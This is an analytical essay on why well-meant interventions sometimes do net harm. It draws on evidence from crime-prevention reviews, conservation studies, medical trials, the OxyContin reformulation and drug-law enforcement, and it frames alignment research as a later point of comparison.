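# What predicts when well-intended interventions do net harm, and whether alignment research shows the same signs

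## What it means for an intervention to backfire

An intervention backfires when it makes the outcome it was meant to improve, or total welfare, worse than it would otherwise have been. Doctors call illness caused by treatment iatrogenic. Sociologists write about unanticipated consequences and perverse effects, public health researchers about paradoxical effects, and energy economists about "backfire" when a more efficient machine raises energy use. There are also cases in development aid, conservation, drug policy and biosecurity, some well documented and some disputed. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. Some critics think that parts of this work speed up the dangers it addresses. One way to examine that claim is to ask what an observer could have noticed in the older cases before the harm occurred, and whether alignment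 research looks similar.

### The comparison with not intervening

Suppose 1,000 people in a district will die next year if nobody does anything. A health programme hands out a drug that prevents 100 deaths by clearing an infection but causes 130 by damaging some patients' hearts. Deaths come to 1,000 − 100 + 130 = 1,030. The net effect is the outcome with the programme minus the outcome without it, here a loss of 30 lives. Its sign (whether the net effect is good or bad, whatever its size) is negative, so the programme has backfired, even though it saved 100 people, many of whom the staff may know by name.

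The figure of 1,000 is the counterfactual, the number of deaths there would have been without the intervention. Nobody can observe it, and last year's figure is a poor estimate of it. If 900 people died last year and the epidemic is growing, deaths can rise to 950 under a programme that is saving 50 lives. The counterfactual also includes whatever other people would have done. Suppose a second agency would have brought a safer drug and cut deaths to 800, but stayed away because the district already had a programme. If the first programme cuts deaths to 900, 100 more people die than if it had never started, even if its drug poisons no one.

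Several disappointments look like backfires and are not. The table varies the same example, with 1,000 deaths as the counterfactual throughout.

| What the programme does | Deaths | Net effect in lives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 100 deaths, causes 130 | 1,030 | −30 | Backfire |
| Prevents none, causes none | 1,000 | 0 | Failure to help |
| Would prevent 100, but people grow careless and 40 die of the infection anyway | 940 | +60 | Benefit partly offset |
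| Prevents 100 deaths from infection, causes 20 from heart damage | 920 | +80 | Side effect smaller than the benefit |
| Prevents 100 with money that could have prevented 300 | 900 | +100 | Worse than the best alternative |

(A useless programme does spend money that somebody could have enjoyed, so a strict count of total welfare would put it slightly below zero. If every waste of money were a backfire the word would lose its use, and such costs fit better under the comparison with the best alternative.)

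The outcome most often mistaken for a backfire is a partly offset benefit. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, granted that seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some accidents, but thought it quite unlikely that fatal accidents would rise overall. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but the owner runs it more because cooling is now cheaper, which adds back 1. The rebound is therefore 10 percent. Only a rebound above 100 percent would be a backfire, and they find little support for rebounds of that size, though they say economists still understand the economy-wide effects poorly.

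Their example also shows that an intervention can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. An owner who runs the machine more gets a cooler room, so welfare falls only if the harm to others, such as pollution from the power station, exceeds that benefit. An efficiency rule could therefore raise energy use and still leave people better off. The drug programme, by contrast, reduces deaths from the infection it targets but increases total deaths. Either kind of failure counts as a backfire, as long as the writer specifies which kind is meant.

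Usage elsewhere varies. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* (Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues, 2019) reports on a workshop where 14 British policymakers, evaluators and researchers separated counterproductive policies from ineffective ones and from by-products. Their example of a counterproductive policy was Scared Straight, which took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Their example of a by-product was the short-term reduction in cardiac deaths from the ban on smoking in public places, which its designers had expected to bring only long-term gains. *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe and Cugelman, 2016) leaves out programmes that merely fail, but counts harmful side effects as backfires even when the programme reaches its goal. That usage suits a designer who wants a list of things to avoid, but it is too broad for asking about net harm,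 since almost any sizeable programme hurts someone.

### When the sign depends on the date and on who is counting

Suppose the drug prevents its 100 deaths straight away, while the 130 deaths from heart damage arrive evenly over twenty years, at 6.5 a year. An evaluator who reports after one year finds a clear success. After ten years the programme is still 35 lives ahead, and the sign turns only in the sixteenth year. Something of this shape happened in Bangladesh, where wells drilled to replace polluted surface water reduced deaths from diarrhoea but, as Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an overarching framework for anticipating and assessing adverse and other*, unintended consequences, recount, exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful concentrations of arsenic. Diarrhoea kills within days and arsenic over years. (Exposure is not death, and the figure alone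 does not settle the sign.)

The answer can also depend on whose welfare is counted. If the 130 deaths occur in the next district, the first district's health office will record the 100 lives saved and none of the deaths. Stratil and colleagues note that the people harmed most may be people the programme never targeted, and participants in the British workshop thought that the most disenfranchised people often suffer the most harm. People can also disagree about whether an effect is bad. A butcher and an animal rights activist would judge a policy that leads people to eat more meat differently, and the majority view in a country may change within a generation. No statistical method can settle whose welfare to count or which effects are bad, so an honest claim of backfire has to state its time horizon and the population it covers.

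### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A programme can backfire even when choosing it was a good decision. Suppose a funder can support a project with a 90 percent chance of saving 200 lives and a 10 percent chance of causing 300 deaths. Its expected value is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 300 = 150 lives saved. A funder who supports many such projects should continue to do so, even though about one in ten will produce a sign reversal (an effect that people expected to be good but that turned out bad).

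Now suppose the unlucky case causes 3,000 deaths instead of 300. The expected value becomes 180 − 300, a loss of 120 lives, even though nine projects in ten still succeed. Statisticians would say that the distribution has a heavy left tail, meaning that a few very harmful cases can outweigh many beneficial ones. So neither a single disaster nor a long run of successes is enough to tell whether a policy of funding such projects is wise. That requires knowing both how likely each outcome is and how large its effect would be, and both are usually missing for the interventions that people argue about most.

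### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. "Risk" covers cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, from calculation or from past statistics. "Uncertainty" covers the rest, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and nobody can form such a group. An insurer covering thousands of similar houses faces risk, while a government trying a new kind of policy mostly faces uncertainty.

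Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) widened the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of how to choose policies whose effects last for decades. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

In many problems, only the size of an effect is uncertain. Engineers may not know whether a flood wall will save 50 houses or 500, but nobody doubts that it will save some. The sign is uncertain too when an intervention has both a benefit and a harm and nobody can show that the harm is smaller. Any of the three kinds of ignorance, about the model, the probabilities or the values, can cause this. If the model of how the drug works leaves out heart damage, the calculation gives +100 when the true figure is −30, and better data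 on infections will not correct it. In the project that might kill 3,000 people, expected gains and losses balance when the chance of disaster is 200 ÷ 3,200, or 6.25 percent. Two experts who put that chance at 3 and 10 percent therefore disagree about whether the project does good, even though their forecasts are fairly close for a rare event. A planner who gives full weight to the next district and one who gives it none will reach opposite signs from the same facts.

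Lempert and colleagues respond by looking for strategies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures, preferably ones that people can adjust as they learn. Some philosophers are more pessimistic and hold that long-run effects are too uncertain for us to say whether an act is good or bad in expectation, a view known as cluelessness.

### Why good intentions miscarry, and why the charge comes easily

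The standard list of causes comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People act in ignorance, because knowledge is incomplete and takes time to gather. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can defeat itself by changing how people behave. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped slow the process he had forecast.

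Merton noted that unanticipated consequences are not necessarily unwelcome. His list of their causes is useful for explaining failures after they happen, but it doesn't help much in predicting them, because ignorance and haste play a part in nearly everything people do, including what works.

A second reason for caution is that opponents of reform have long claimed that it backfires. Hirschman sorted two centuries of their objections into three theses. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen what it aims to improve, the futility thesis is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier gain. The perversity thesis was the most popular. Critics of the English Poor Laws argued that relief for the poor encouraged idleness and so produced poverty. Parliament acted on that theory in 1834 by making the workhouse the only form of relief, which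 caused harms of its own that soon led to riots. A century and a half later, Charles Murray made much the same case against American welfare programmes.

Hirschman claimed that perverse effects exist but occur far less often than people allege. He did not try to refute Murray, and the repetition of the argument does not show that it is false. Critics of minimum wage laws, for instance, treat lost jobs as certain when theory allows effects in either direction. In Colombia, most local accounts held that a 1936 law meant to turn tenants into owners had instead led landlords to evict them. Hirschman reviewed the record and concluded that the law had been slandered and had produced a variety of useful results. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) similarly found that evidence sometimes supports objections to newer reforms, but that these objections are often speculation.

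Hirschman didn't count cases, though, and the main argument that backfires are rare depends on policymaking being repetitive and incremental, as it usually is, so that officials can notice a perverse tendency and correct it. That is reassuring for policies that can be revised, such as bus timetables, but much less so for an act that someone performs once and cannot undo. Stibe and Cugelman also point out that people who report a backfire risk embarrassment and even the loss of their funding, which probably keeps many cases out of journals. Participants in the British workshop said that evidence of harm has to meet a higher standard of proof than evidence of benefit. Some accusations of backfire can therefore be loose even while real backfires go unreported, and finding out how often interventions really backfire (the base rate) requires counting cases.

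### What would count as a predictor

A feature of an intervention predicts backfire if people could have observed it before the harm and it is more common among interventions that backfired than among those that did not. "The designers overlooked something" fails the first condition because nobody can observe an oversight until someone discovers what was missed.

Collections of disaster stories tend to skip the second condition. Suppose 10 of 100 interventions backfired, and 8 of those 10 shared a feature. If 72 of the 90 that did not backfire also have the feature, it appears in 80 percent of both groups, and interventions with it backfire 8 times in 80, which is the same 10 percent as the overall rate. If only 18 of the 90 have it, interventions with it backfire 8 times in 26, or about 31 percent. The 8 bad cases are identical in both versions, so finding out whether the feature predicts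 backfiring requires comparison cases, meaning similar interventions that did not backfire.

Cases from aid, conservation, drug policy and biosecurity suggest five candidates:

- Worse replacement: something more harmful can take the place of what the intervention removes.
- Reason to resist: the intervention gives others a motive to seize, attack or pre-empt it.
- Unmeasured harm: a plausible route to serious harm lies outside the outcomes that anyone is tracking.
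- Irreversible step: nobody can withdraw the action, or stop its effects, once harm appears.
- Hazard creation: the work makes, holds or publicises the danger it should guard against.

These are hypotheses that people formed by looking at failures, and that method makes any common feature look like a warning sign. The features may also affect harm in different ways. An irreversible step, for example, might not make harm more likely, but it removes the chance of correction that Hirschman was counting on, so any harm lasts longer.

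## How often well-meant interventions do net harm

Testing these five features requires a base rate of harm, which few fields have. The two best systematic counts come from crime prevention, where 3.4 percent of results were harmful, and from conservation, where 32.2 percent were. The researchers counted different things, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

### Crime prevention

Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, drew on 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that gathers all the studies it can find on a social programme, including unpublished ones. The reviews covered 574 studies with control groups and gave 645 effect sizes, each measuring the difference in offending between people who went through a programme and people who did not. Welsh and Rocque called an effect harmful if the treated group did worse by a statistically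 significant margin, one that luck alone would seldom produce. They found 22 harmful effects, each from a different study, so about one study in 26 showed harm.

| Programme | Effect sizes | Significantly beneficial | Null | Significantly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 |
| Scared Straight | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
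| Follow-up visits after domestic violence calls | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Custodial against non-custodial sentences | 27 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Court-ordered domestic violence programmes | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Anti-bullying programmes | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
| Seven other kinds, including mentoring and parent training | 251 | 83 | 168 | 0 |

Some of the 22 harmful results are probably flukes. At the usual significance threshold, a programme with no effect will look harmful about 2.5 percent of the time. If all 391 null results came from programmes that did nothing, chance would also have produced about ten harmful results. Drug courts and boot camps each produced five harmful results, but chance more easily explains those from drug courts. If the courts had no effect, about four of their 154 results would look harmful by chance, and 71 were beneficial. Among the 43 boot camp results, chance would produce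 about one harmful result, and harmful results outnumber beneficial ones.

Even the boot camp result is uncertain, because Welsh and Rocque class only 3 of the 22 harmful studies as true experiments, and none of those 3 tested a boot camp. In the other 19, the treated group may have been more likely to reoffend from the start. Ten of the 22 studies also reported neutral or good effects on other outcomes, so a harmful effect on one measure of crime does not establish net harm.

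Whether a programme counts as harmful can also depend on when its effects are measured. Three years after a Montreal programme for disruptive boys, mothers rated the treated boys as more delinquent than the controls, though teachers and the boys themselves did not. Later follow-ups found no harm. Welsh and Rocque used the latest follow-up wherever there were several, so they left this case out. They also excluded programmes aimed at places instead of people. They left out the best-known harmful programme, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, because none of the 15 reviews had included it.

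### Conservation

Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (2024), in *The positive impact of conservation action*, started from 1,445 studies and kept the 186 that let them compare the rate of change in biodiversity under an intervention with the counterfactual rate without action. When a study measured more than one thing, such as several species, they treated each as a separate trial, which gave 665 trials. They sorted these into four categories, plus a remainder where the intervention made no difference. The bird populations in the table are invented to show how the sorting works.

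| Category | With the project | Without it | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positive | Birds increase by 5% | They increase by 2%, hold steady or decline | 45.4% |
| Relative positive | Birds decline by 5% | They decline by 10% | 20.6% |
| Relative negative | Birds increase by 5% | They increase by 10% | 11.6% |
| Absolute negative | Birds decline by 10% | They decline by 5%, hold steady or increase | 20.6% |
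| No difference | Same change | Same change | 1.8% |

The labels are a little misleading because "absolute" refers to whether the bird population grew or declined, not to the size of the project's effect. A project that holds growth to 5 percent when it would have been 20 percent does more damage than one that turns a 5 percent decline into a 6 percent decline, but only the second is an absolute negative. Both negative categories are backfires, so the total backfire rate is 32.2 percent.

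Langhammer and colleagues trace many of the 137 absolute negatives to side effects on untargeted species. In the United States, herbicide meant for invasive plants harmed native wildflowers. In India, workers who pulled invasive algae off a reef helped it spread and establish itself elsewhere. Removing a top predator can also let smaller predators multiply. Protected areas with too little enforcement and money did worse than unprotected land, and one marine reserve sheltered the predators of the species it was meant to help. The average effect was still strongly positive, both overall and for each of the four kinds of intervention with the most trials.

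The 32.2 percent is a share of trials, though, and there were between three and four trials per study. A reserve that helps six kinds of fish and hurts one counts as six positive trials and one negative trial, but most people would call it a single successful project. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many projects did net harm.

### Significance and direction

The larger problem in comparing the two counts is that Welsh and Rocque required statistical significance, while Langhammer and colleagues sorted trials by direction, however small the difference. If 1,000 programmes had no effect, about 500 would still appear to do worse than their controls by chance, about 25 of them significantly worse. The apparent rate of harm would therefore be about 50 percent when counted by direction but only 2.5 percent when counted by significance.

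Medicine offers real data on which to try both methods. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, went through 51 trials that a British public programme had funded, with 85 comparisons between a new treatment and a control. The control was significantly better in 4 of them, or 5 percent. But the new treatment came out ahead by any margin at all in only 52, which leaves 33, or 39 percent, where it did not. So the same trials yield a harm rate of 5 percent or 39 percent, depending on the ruler. (In 85 percent of the comparisons the control was itself an active treatment. Losing to it usually means that patients would have been better off with the older therapy, which is a long way from their being better off with none.)

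For cancer trials in the United States, Dent and Raftery cite an earlier analysis in which the control was significantly better in 45 of 654 comparisons, or 7 percent. Across these three collections, the share of significant results favoring the control therefore ranges from about 3 to 7 percent. The true rate of harm could be higher or lower, because chance inflates these figures and small studies deflate them by missing real harm. In 24 percent of the British comparisons, the result was too imprecise to rule out either an important benefit or an important harm, so these null results don't show that the intervention was harmless.

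### Harm that nobody looks for or reports

A count can include only the harms that someone measured. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, sampled reviews from Cochrane, the medical counterpart of the Campbell Collaboration, and examined 1,567 interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment. The reviews put a number on harms for only 577 of them. For 127 there was a statistically significant harm, which is 8.1 percent of all the interventions but 22 percent of those where anybody had measured. The true share probably lies somewhere between, since reviewers are likelier to look for harm where they expect it. (The 127 may include side effects smaller than the benefit, so this is not a count of backfires.)

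Aid is less well documented, and there seems to be no count of net harm for it like the ones above. A report from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, found that only 10 percent of aid assessments qualify as impact evaluations. Many of the others are trip reports and meeting summaries, which cannot reveal net harm. Evaluators also often aren't asked to look for unintended effects. *Assessing International Development Cooperation* graded 90 sets of instructions for evaluations of Dutch policy by how far they asked about such effects. Thirty did not mention them, and 4 received the top grade. Rana, Koch and Diem, in *Progress and pitfalls when evaluating the unintended effects of public policy*, searched 254 German programme evaluations by machine and also doubt that such documents give a complete picture. Green (2021), in *The Top 10 unintended effects of international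 cooperation*, passes on a ranking of the unintended effects that Dutch evaluators have found most often, but warns that an effect may appear rare because evaluators overlook it.

Researchers also find some harms that they do not publish. The criminologist Joan McCord argued that most harmful results never reach the journals, and 15 of Welsh and Rocque's 22 studies were dissertations or unpublished government reports, so someone who read only the published literature would have found seven. That is a good reason to search widely, but it doesn't show that the studies went unpublished because they found harm. To show that, one would also need to know what share of the other 552 studies were unpublished.

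The crime figures also suggest that some harmful results may be missing. Seven kinds of programme produced 168 null results and no harmful ones. If those programmes had no effect, chance alone should have produced about four harmful results. Most of the programmes may help a little, which would make such results rarer, or a few harmful results may have gone unpublished. There is a clear incentive not to publish them. 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations in development, acknowledges that some evaluations find participants worse off than they would have been without the programme, and that such findings dishearten staff and donors.

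Langhammer and colleagues tested for publication bias and judged it minimal. In one test, they found that it would take 1,280 missing studies with no effect to overturn the positive average. This is good evidence that conservation helps on average, but much weaker evidence about the share of trials that do harm, because a few dozen missing failures could raise that share noticeably and still leave the average clearly positive. They also searched only in English, and half of their studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

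Selection can also exaggerate harm. Osman, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail*, compiled 65 studies of attempts to change behaviour, including advertisements against sugary drinks that led people to drink more of them. They conclude that failures are "surprisingly common". But they kept only articles that used words such as "backfire", "rebound" or "boomerang", so their search would have found failures however rare they are. Social comparisons, such as telling people how much energy their neighbours use, feature in 40 percent of the 65 studies. That could mean social comparisons are risky, or only that researchers test them often.

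### One disaster among many successes

Suppose the reporting were perfect and the base rate turned out to be 1 percent. With a heavy left tail, the interventions could still do net harm overall. If 99 projects are each worth +1 and the hundredth is worth −200, the total is 99 − 200 = −101. Somebody who evaluates 30 of the 100 at random has a 70 percent chance of missing the bad one and reporting unbroken success. (A single great success can rescue the total in the same way. Replace one of the +1 projects with one worth +300 and the sum becomes 98 + 300 − 200 = +198.)

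Effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good, often hold that the best charities do many times more good than typical ones. The philosophy paper *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the reasons for believing this also support believing that the worst interventions do many times more harm than merely bad ones. If that is right, the best intervention in a class doesn't give a fair idea of the value of the whole class, contrary to a suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill.

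One of their new arguments concerns crowding out. If your arrival deters a more competent person who would have reached a very important goal, much as the first drug programme kept the second agency away, the world loses as much as it would have gained had you reached the goal yourself. Losses can therefore be as large as gains, at least where the other person would have succeeded and does not simply try again later. But this is little evidence of how often such losses occur. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the probability that somebody reaches it is 10 percent if you join in and 4 percent if you stay away. Joining is worth (0.10 − 0.04) × 1,000 = +60, even though in some possible worlds your presence prevents success. The expected value is negative only if joining lowers the overall chance of success, which has to be argued case by case.

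Another of their arguments starts from the way people estimate a charity's value by multiplying many quantities together. For bed nets, these might be the number of nets, the share of families who use them, the risk of malaria and the protection a net gives. Products of many independent factors tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. But log-normal values are always positive, so the argument can account for harm only if at least one factor can be negative.

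If that is true, the argument is strong, because whatever multiplies the benefits also multiplies the damage. A treatment that saves or ends 2 lives per 1,000 users will save or end 2,000 if a million people take it. Harmful treatments are usually less likely to reach that scale, because people try a treatment on a few hundred patients and expand it if it works. This protection fails when the harm arrives late, when nobody measures it, or when the intervention can't be tried on a small scale first. So bed nets probably have little chance of doing great harm, while interventions that go straight to full scale have a good deal more.

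The counts from crime prevention and conservation can't establish how common catastrophic harm is. The harmful crime programmes had samples of between 32 and 8,399 people, too few for any evaluation to contain a catastrophe. Langhammer and colleagues measure each effect relative to the ordinary variation in the data, which allows comparisons between frogs and forests but doesn't show how much of either was lost.

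Even a long record of success gives a funder limited assurance that a programme does more good than harm. If each success has a value of 1 and each disaster a value of −200, the programme breaks even when one project in 201 is a disaster. At that rate, there is still a 5 percent chance that 600 projects will pass without one. Few funders have 600 comparable projects to look back on, so those who want to avoid a disaster need some way other than their track record to recognise it. Preventing the one disaster in this example is worth as much as carrying out 200 good projects, which is why Kokotajlo and Oprea count research into such risks among the best opportunities for doing good.

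## Drug policies whose target is replaced by something worse

The first of the five features, worse replacement, is present when something more harmful can take the place of what an intervention removes. This requires that people still want what the removed thing gave them, that they can get a substitute, and that the substitute does more harm than the original. If only the first two conditions hold, the policy fails without backfiring. For example, when American officials restricted certain ingredients of methamphetamine, producers switched to unregulated ones and prices rose only briefly, as Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) recount in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*.

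Not everybody has to switch for the policy to backfire. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a pill that kills 1 percent of its users each year, so that 10 of them die. A policy takes the pill away, 600 people give up drugs, and 400 move to a drug that kills 3 percent. Deaths rise to 12, even though most people quit. If the pill kills a share p of its users and the substitute a share q, deaths rise whenever the share who switch exceeds p ÷ q, which here is one third. (This leaves out people who would have started on the pill later and now never will. Supporters of such policies often hope for exactly that benefit, and it takes years to appear.)

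### The reformulation of OxyContin

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in 1996. Each pill slowly released enough of the drug for 12 hours, but crushing or dissolving the pill released the whole dose at once. People could then snort or inject it, with a higher risk of addiction and death. In April 2010, with the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. In August it stopped sending the old version to pharmacies. Patients who swallowed their pills whole got the same relief as before, and self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014.

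Heroin deaths, which had been fairly steady for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. The timing alone proves little, because many states were also closing suspect pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions in those years. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. Their basic model is:

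heroin deaths in state s and year t = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × earlier misuse in state s + error

αₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, and γₜ accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as cheaper heroin. δₜ is the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 associated with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, relative to 2009. The method assumes that without the new pill, heroin deaths would have followed parallel trends in states with high and low misuse. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but δₜ was close to zero in every year before the change. It then jumped and kept growing through 2013.

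By 2013, each extra percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the new pill meant about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Rhode Island's earlier misuse rate was 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, so the model implies about 2.2 more deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island. Misuse also fell by about 0.8 points after the change for each point of earlier misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point by which the new pill cut misuse, or roughly one extra death a year for every 320 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

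Other explanations fit less well. If broader opioid policies were responsible, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but it did not. Leaving out Florida, which was closing its "pill mills", made little difference to the results, and heroin prices did not fall faster in the states with more misuse.

The best-known estimate from this work is less secure. Alpert and colleagues attribute "as much as 80%" of the growth in the national heroin death rate between 2010 and 2013 to the reformulation, because the rate rose by 101 percent and their model predicts a rise of only 21 percent in a state with no earlier misuse. No such state existed, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. Some researchers also doubt that the reformulation caused the rise. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a study of drug users'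 own accounts, describes the earlier findings as mixed and cites work in which the switch to heroin began before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but point out that this doesn't explain a sharp break in 2010.

### How the net effect changes with the horizon

The new pill may have prevented deaths from OxyContin, so a rise in heroin deaths does not by itself show that it backfired. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked at both in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They used monthly data to estimate when each trend broke. The trend in heroin deaths most probably broke the month after the old pill left the market, and they found no downward break at that time in deaths from any of the seven other opioids that federal officials track. They then sorted states by earlier oxycodone consumption and by earlier heroin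 deaths, a rough sign of how easily people could get heroin. The break in heroin deaths was largest in states above the median on both measures, as one would expect if a substitute has to be within reach.

When they added heroin and opioid deaths together, they found no decline. A heroin death seemed to replace each opioid death that the new pill prevented. An Axios journalist noted in *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) that the raw numbers fluctuate more than this suggests. Lieber replied that opioid deaths were flat or falling slightly from August 2010 until the end of 2013 and then rose again. One-for-one substitution therefore describes a period of about three years, during which the reformulation failed to reduce deaths but did not clearly increase them.

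Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017. From 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegal fentanyl, rose much faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been common. They argue that the new pill sent many users to illegal dealers, whose suppliers met the extra demand by cutting heroin with cheap fentanyl. Cocaine deaths also rose in these states, but almost all of the increase was in deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid, so the harm probably reached people who had never misused a painkiller.

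| Last year of data | Estimate by | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Alpert and colleagues | No detectable change in all overdose deaths |
| 2013 | Powell and Pacula | 1.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000, a rise of 14% |
| 2017 | Powell and Pacula | 11.6 more overdose deaths per 100,000, a rise of over 100% |

The reformulation would have looked useless to an evaluator who stopped in 2013 and disastrous to one who waited until 2017. The later estimate is more fragile. By 2017, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 20.4 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people. Multiplying that by the average misuse rate of about 0.57 percent gives 11.6 more deaths per 100,000, but this again assumes a comparison with an imaginary country where nobody had misused OxyContin. Using Illinois, which had the lowest observed rate at 0.26 percent, as the comparison gives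 (0.57 − 0.26) × 20.4, or about 6 more deaths per 100,000.

The calculation also implies that overdose deaths would have declined after 2010 without the new pill, which Powell and Pacula admit may come from extrapolating too far. To check whether their result was due to chance, they shuffled the misuse rates among the states 999 times, and the real pattern stood out from the shuffled ones. This test can't rule out that fentanyl reached the states with the most misuse first for some unrelated reason, such as trafficking routes. It is fairly safe to say that the reformulation increased heroin deaths, and it likely increased total deaths by 2017, but the size of that increase is very uncertain.

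The net effect could reverse again if the new pill keeps young people from ever starting on opioids, but that benefit would come late. Powell and Pacula looked for early evidence of it by counting people who entered heroin treatment for the first time, and found that their number rose faster in the more exposed states. Any benefit for new users was too small to see by 2017.

### What people could have known in 2010

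Two of the three conditions were visible beforehand. People addicted to opioids still want them when a pill changes, and heroin, a close chemical relative, was already on sale. In surveys, including one from 2003, between 50 and 85 percent of recent heroin users reported misusing other opioids first. These facts made switching to heroin plausible but not certain, because many users of prescription pills might refuse to accept the drawbacks and dangers of buying an illegal drug.

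The third condition was only partly visible. Heroin was known to be more lethal, but the largest estimated losses came from fentanyl, which spread through the market several years later. A forecaster who listed the substitutes on sale in 2010 would have correctly predicted harm but badly underestimated its size. If sellers can invent new products, the worst substitute may not exist when the policy begins.

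Regulators also had an encouraging precedent. People began injecting a painkiller called Talwin in the 1970s, and in 1982 its maker added naloxone, a drug that blocks the high. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how arrests and emergency visits involving Talwin fell, which persuaded officials that the change had worked. But heroin was becoming cheaper in the same decade, and it is still unclear how much each contributed to the decline. Statistics about Talwin also could not show whether its former users had switched to another drug.

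Other painkiller restrictions from the same period are a harder test of the feature. Powell and Pacula cite studies in which prescription monitoring and laws on pain clinics reduced overdoses, although addiction persisted and heroin was just as available. The evidence on monitoring is mixed, however, and some researchers have linked it to more heroin poisonings. These restrictions may have had different effects from the OxyContin change because they were easier to get around. Alpert and colleagues note that dealers can bring pills in from states with looser rules, so fewer users need to turn to heroin. Purdue, the only legal maker of OxyContin, withdrew the old version everywhere at once. If that explanation is right, removing a drug suddenly and completely, as people usually hope a policy will, increases the danger from a worse replacement.

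The term "well-intended" fits the regulators who promoted abuse-deterrent drugs better than it fits Purdue, which reformulated the pill. DiMario and colleagues examined more than 80 internal Purdue documents from 1996 to 2010 and concluded that the company first proposed a crush-resistant pill to protect its patents and keep out a generic competitor. Purdue won its case against that competitor in 2006, then slowed the work until 2009. The documents don't rule out that Purdue also wanted to reduce misuse. Evans and colleagues report that the FDA made abuse-deterrent drugs a national priority and that five states required insurers to cover them. But in 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, told Axios that these drugs were no "silver bullet" and asked for more money to intercept opioids in the mail.

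Canadian officials faced a dispute over whether to make tamper-resistant opioid pills compulsory. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* found evidence that these pills deter snorting and injecting, but most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve that kind of tampering, so the possible benefit was limited even without people switching to other drugs.

### Police action and violence

When police remove a dealer, a leader or a shipment from an illegal drug market, the customers and their money remain, and somebody else can step in. *Effect of drug law enforcement on drug market violence* (2011), by Werb and colleagues, reviewed 15 studies of whether enforcement affects violence. In 14 of them, more enforcement went with more violence. Two of the 15 used mathematical models rather than observations, and almost all the evidence came from the United States.

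RAND Europe, a research institute, updated this work for the British Home Office in *The impact of drug-related law enforcement activity on serious violence and homicide* (Wadsworth, Pardal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reviewed 33 studies, including 14 about Mexico and 9 about the United States, and rated 18 as high quality, 8 as medium and 7 as low. The table follows their classification, with one correction to the first row.

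| Type of action | Studies | More violence | Mixed | No change | Less violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective local enforcement | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Removing leaders | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacking or removing ordinary members | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug arrests or charges | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eradicating crops | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
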